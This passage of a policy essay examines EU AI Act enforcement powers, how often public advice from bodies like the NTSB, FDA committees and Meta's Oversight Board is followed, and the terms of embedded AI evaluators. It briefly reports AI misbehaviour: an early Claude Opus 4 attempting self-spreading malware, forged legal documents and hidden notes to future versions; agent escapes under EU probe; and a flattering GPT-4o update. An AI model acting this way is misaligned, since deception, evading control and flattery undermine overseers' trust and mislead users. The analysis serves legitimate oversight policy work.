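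The third power is stronger than it sounds because it is backed by fines. *Article 93* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission "request" that a developer fix a problem or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion for ignoring a request. For a fast-growing company, the limit is lower relative to its current size because it is based on the previous year's turnover.

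The developer can also offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary too, but Christoph notes that companies that refuse can expect more requests for information.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission may use these powers. The Commission's evaluators can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they were testing. This is far more than outside evaluators usually get by agreement with developers.

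If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, including this one. Before fining a developer, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

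The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, welcomed the access and emergency powers in the Commission's draft. But Uuk (2026) objected in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft didn't set a length for evaluations or require publication of their results. He also called it arbitrary to allow emergency measures only before proceedings open, since a long investigation could uncover an urgent danger later. The final text kept that limit but added a requirement that outside experts declare their interests.

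The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Its AI Office sent its first binding requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

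In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of the Commission using the Act to restrict a frontier model.

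The break-ins are a harder case because they happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Four members of the European Parliament say the current rules do not cover research and testing. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's market.

Europe also has trouble getting access to American models. After the US export controls, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The AI Office is small for its task. It had more than 140 employees, over 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New Indian Express later put the total at about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations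 on the Act, thinks that is far too few.

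## Whether publicity makes companies follow advice

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would let a developer reject government testers' advice as long as it published their findings and its response. Such a law would change few releases unless companies take advice more seriously when it is public. Several older bodies rely largely on publicity to get their advice followed, and their records show how well this works.

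### From a published warning to a changed decision

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe disclosure rules as a cycle: people use published information to make choices, and companies respond to those choices. For a warning about an AI model, the cycle has five links:

1. Someone publishes the warning while it can still affect the decision.
2. People with power over the company notice it.
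3. They understand it.
4. They care enough to act, for example by switching to a rival, suing or passing a law.
5. The company expects this and changes its plans.

If each step has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance that all of them happen is only about a third. If the public reaction would cost a company $100 million, its expected loss from ignoring the warning is then about $33 million. At the earlier estimate that a day's delay costs Anthropic about $18 million, avoiding that loss would justify holding a model back for less than two days.

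For AI, the second link is probably the strongest, since reporters follow the largest developers closely. The third is much weaker. METR didn't trust its own estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, so a hospital manager choosing software could hardly have judged them better. The fourth is weak for the worst dangers, because most of the people an epidemic would harm are not the developer's customers. A business that buys a model to write code has little commercial reason to care whether the model also helps someone grow a pathogen. Government officials are more likely to have both the power and a reason to act.

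There is good evidence that companies react to publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose fines for safety violations exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared otherwise similar cases just above and just below that amount. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer safety rules. One release improved compliance about as much as 210 extra inspections. But these employers had broken binding rules, and inspectors could fine their neighbors for doing the same, whereas a company that rejects advice has broken no rule.

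### What success rates measure

Three bodies that mostly advise have records long enough to study. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and recommends changes. The FDA's advisory committees are panels of outside experts who vote on drugs in public meetings. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The NTSB figure in the table comes from the agency's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the FDA figure from a 2023 study by Joseph Daval and colleagues, and the Oversight Board figure from the board's own count.

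| Adviser | Share followed | What counts as followed |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 90% of recommendations closed in 2025 | The NTSB considers the recipient's action acceptable |
| FDA committees | 88% of votes, 2010-2021 | The FDA's decision matches the majority vote |
| Oversight Board, policy advice | About three-quarters, 2021-2024 | Meta has acted, reports progress, or says it already does what the board asked |

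These rates can't be ranked because each measures something different. An adviser can also inflate any of them by asking for things the recipient already meant to do.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend changes but can't order them. Federal law requires the Transportation Department, but not private companies, to answer each recommendation it receives from the NTSB within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

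The acceptance rate for NTSB recommendations has long been high. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates this steady are probably cumulative, so they would not show individual bad years. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable.

The rate leaves out recommendations that are still open. Among recommendations closed in 2025, the federal agency for road safety had accepted five and refused none, but 62 others remained open because the NTSB found the agency's responses unacceptable. At the end of the year, the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard together had 197 open recommendations with unacceptable responses, some of them many years old.

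Counts by journalists, which use other definitions, show fewer recommendations being followed. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2000 were refused or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. The rail regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism center's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

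Requiring a reply to recommendations lets the public see weak excuses. After one accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to remind its inspectors of the risks when an airline merges or loses many of its staff. The FAA replied that it had already told all its employees about the accident, and considered the matter finished. That message predated the recommendation and did not emphasize the guidance on those risks. The NTSB recorded the response as unacceptable and published both sides of the exchange, but the FAA took no further action.

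Even a well-publicized disaster does not guarantee action. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report in January 2026. Six months later, according to the NTSB, its chair said the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the serious gaps, although she credited Congress with significant progress. The urgent recommendations asked for narrow changes that officials could order themselves, while some of the later ones needed new legislation.

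Publicity may not be the NTSB's only source of influence. In 2025 it also recorded 356 "safety actions", which include fixes operators make during an investigation. After a light rail car hit the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator cut the speed limit on the approach to end-of-track stations from 15 to 5 miles an hour. The operator had just had an accident and was talking to experts about the cause, so it may not have needed public pressure. An AI developer is harder to convince when the harm hasn't happened yet.

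### FDA advisory committees

FDA advisory committees advise a government agency, so their record shows how much public expert advice influences officials, not companies. The FDA can depart from a committee's vote, and estimates of how often it does so vary with the counting method. Daval and colleagues found that it approved 97% of new drugs after a favorable vote but turned down only 67% after an unfavorable one, which suggests the FDA is more lenient than its advisers.

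In contrast, an earlier study by Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of committee recommendations from 2008 to 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. One possible reason for the difference is how long each study followed the drugs. If the FDA rejects a drug after a favorable vote and approves it three years later, a study that follows the drug long enough will count this as agreement.

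The most famous disagreement concerned Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten committee members voted that the one favorable trial was not adequate primary evidence that the drug worked. One was uncertain, and none voted that it was. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. Medicare, the government health insurer for older Americans, then decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. Medicare did its own assessment, so its decision wasn't due only to the committee. But publishing the vote and the evidence gave Medicare, which also had power over Biogen's sales, good grounds to doubt the drug.

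The FDA usually chooses whether to hold a meeting. Meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. A government tester of AI models could have nearly all of its advice accepted and still have little influence if developers or officials sent it only the easy cases.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding because Meta has promised to carry them out unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on general policy are only advice, but Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days.

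In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech he streamed on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. In June Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to remove the video and a nonbinding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

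This case is only weak evidence that binding rulings work better than advice, because the ruling was much easier for Meta to follow. Removing one old video does a company almost no harm, while suspending a head of government could lose it access to a country. Meta might also have resisted a binding order to suspend him, or never have agreed to let the board issue one. Comparing a ruling and advice from the same board removes some differences, such as the board's reputation, but not the difference in what Meta would have to do.

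Meta has sometimes left its Oversight Board out of its largest decisions. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April, when the new rules were already in force, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, feared the methods could help someone start a pandemic. That December, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

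The government passed on this advice but did not order anyone to follow it. Both journals delayed publishing the papers, and in January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. Because the advice came before publication, delaying the papers still kept the methods out of circulation.

The advice lasted about three months. In February, participants at a meeting called by the World Health Organization favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. Nobody had a working system for giving the withheld details only to scientists who needed them. In March the biosecurity board read revised papers, which made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's main findings. *Nature* published in May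 and *Science* in June. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the organizers had tilted the March meeting toward publication.

The journals formally followed the board's advice both times, but after the first recommendation, the people who disagreed with it concentrated on persuading the board to change it. The journals lost little by printing a paper six months late. An AI company would have more at stake and might put much more effort into persuading the reviewer to withdraw a warning.

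### Influence or easy advice?

One way to tell whether a recipient followed advice or would have done the same thing anyway is to separate welcome advice from unwelcome advice, as Daval and colleagues did with favorable and unfavorable votes. This helps, but FDA staff brief the advisory committees before they vote, so agreement may partly reflect the agency's influence on its advisers.

Comparing similar decisions that did and didn't receive publicity or public comment can help show whether it made a difference. Johnson's study is convincing because companies got a press release only if their fines reached a fixed cutoff. Weaker comparisons can mislead, as the raw figures on public comments at the EPA did.

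Each AI developer could give the reviewer a sealed statement of its planned release date, safeguards and restrictions before seeing the reviewer's findings. Comparing that plan with what the developer eventually did would show what it changed after receiving the advice. A developer could misstate its plan so that changes it already intended looked like concessions, for example by giving an unrealistically early launch date. The comparison would therefore work best for technical safeguards that the reviewer could check in the model it received.

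### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The clearest public case of outside advice against deploying a frontier model dates from May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and that this version could not cause a catastrophe this way. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

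Anthropic published this advice and its reply in the model's system card. Its own staff had seen similar behavior and thought the main cause was that the early version readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model for a particular use. In most of its tests, Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal no matter what. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset with harmful system prompts. It changed the training in several ways and reported that the final model very rarely followed such instructions.

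Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, and concluded from its own tests of similar situations that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final version, but thought companies that neither admitted nor reduced such risks were far worse.

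Anthropic changed the model rather than ignoring Apollo's advice, though it already knew about the problem and might have made the change anyway. Public pressure did not force the change, because the advice was published with the finished model, and Fortune (2025) covered it two days after the launch. Anthropic may still have taken more care because it intended to publish the criticism. A second test by Apollo would have cost little, and it was the only way for outsiders to learn whether the advice still applied.

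### Has a company released a model against advice since?

No company seems to have publicly gone against an outside evaluator's advice not to release a finished model since then. This is weak evidence that companies listen, because most evaluators report test results without recommending for or against release, and much of what government testers write is secret. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had no verdict from Apollo to follow or reject.

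OpenAI did not heed a vaguer warning a month before Claude Opus 4 came out. Some expert testers said that an update to its GPT-4o model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on April 25, 2025, because users who tried it had liked it. The update flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users complained loudly, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch. The testers' doubts became public only in OpenAI's account of its mistake. Ordinary users noticed the flattery, but they would not notice that a model had become better at helping with a biological weapon.

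Outside criticism has changed what a company tells the public. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed the danger that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly, and promised a further review if the revision affected its opinions (METR, 2026). But the review appeared in May, three months after the model went on sale.

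A later dispute shows why it matters who writes the summary. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report said an overall speedup above two was plausible, although the company's best estimate was slightly lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without access to the private version, METR could not have known that Anthropic was less certain than its public statement implied.

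### Who controls what embedded assessors publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have editorial independence. But in negotiations as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators' staff working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

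Under the terms announced since then, evaluators' freedom depends on which company they work with and how well that company knows them. The table's information on Anthropic comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its information on OpenAI comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

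| Assessor | What it does | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly equal to the company's own risk assessors | METR; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, looking for models that try to evade control | Apollo; OpenAI may redact, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

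OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, and OpenAI can ask any of them to delay publication. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyze models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

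A company can influence a report without editing it by deciding what the assessor sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team may speak to. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

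Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo finds independent proof. This rule helps keep false rumors out of the report. But if an engineer said the team had skipped a test to meet a launch date, and nobody had written that decision down, OpenAI could block a true account by declining to confirm it. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which would at least let readers know the rule existed.

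Depending on a company for money or access can also restrain an evaluator. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that METR receives computing credits from companies it works with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But a company can still decline to renew a six-week pilot after a harsh report, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation.

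Publicity helped bring about these arrangements, which give outsiders more access. Altman promised "employee-like access" after the Hugging Face break-in became widely known, and OpenAI says the program also supports its commitments under the accord with the White House. Two months later, critics could compare the program's terms with his promise. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors for worthwhile investigations, but he concludes that the program falls short of Altman's commitment. The reported terms cover access and publication, but they don't require either company to respond to recommendations or delay releasing a model until an assessor has finished.

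### Conditions that give advice weight

The timing of advice matters most when nobody can undo the decision. The biosecurity board's advice worked for a while because the journals had not yet printed the papers, and the same would be true of a model whose weights had not yet been published. METR criticized Anthropic's February report after the launch, so its criticism could only improve the record. Late criticism can still get a hosted model withdrawn, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

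A duty to reply is a small burden and helps outsiders, but the adviser should judge whether the reply is adequate. The NTSB refused to count a message that the FAA had sent before receiving the recommendation. The Oversight Board's total, by contrast, includes advice that Meta says it was already following. The FRONTIER Act would take the stricter approach by having its private auditors judge each response. Even so, the FAA's refusals show that a recipient can explain itself every time without acting on the advice.

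Advisers also need control over what they publish, including whether to describe what the company kept from them. Narrow redactions are a reasonable exception when a finding would help an attacker, provided advisers can challenge the redactions in public.

Even a well-timed, candid warning works only if someone who reads it has some power over the company. Medicare could refuse to pay for Aduhelm, and the US government could take Fable 5 off the market after Amazon's researchers reported a flaw. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. If this means that the reviewer itself must impose the consequence, it is too strong, because the NTSB has no such power and still gets many of its recommendations adopted. But if no customer, court or official could act on a warning, a developer could ignore it with little risk.

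Recipients of advice readily make narrow changes, such as lowering a speed limit or revising a paragraph, but resist major ones, such as suspending a prime minister's accounts. For a leading AI company, giving up a launch is among the biggest sacrifices an adviser could ask for. The acceptance rates of 75% to 90% are therefore better evidence of how often developers would add a recommended filter than of how often they would agree not to release a model.
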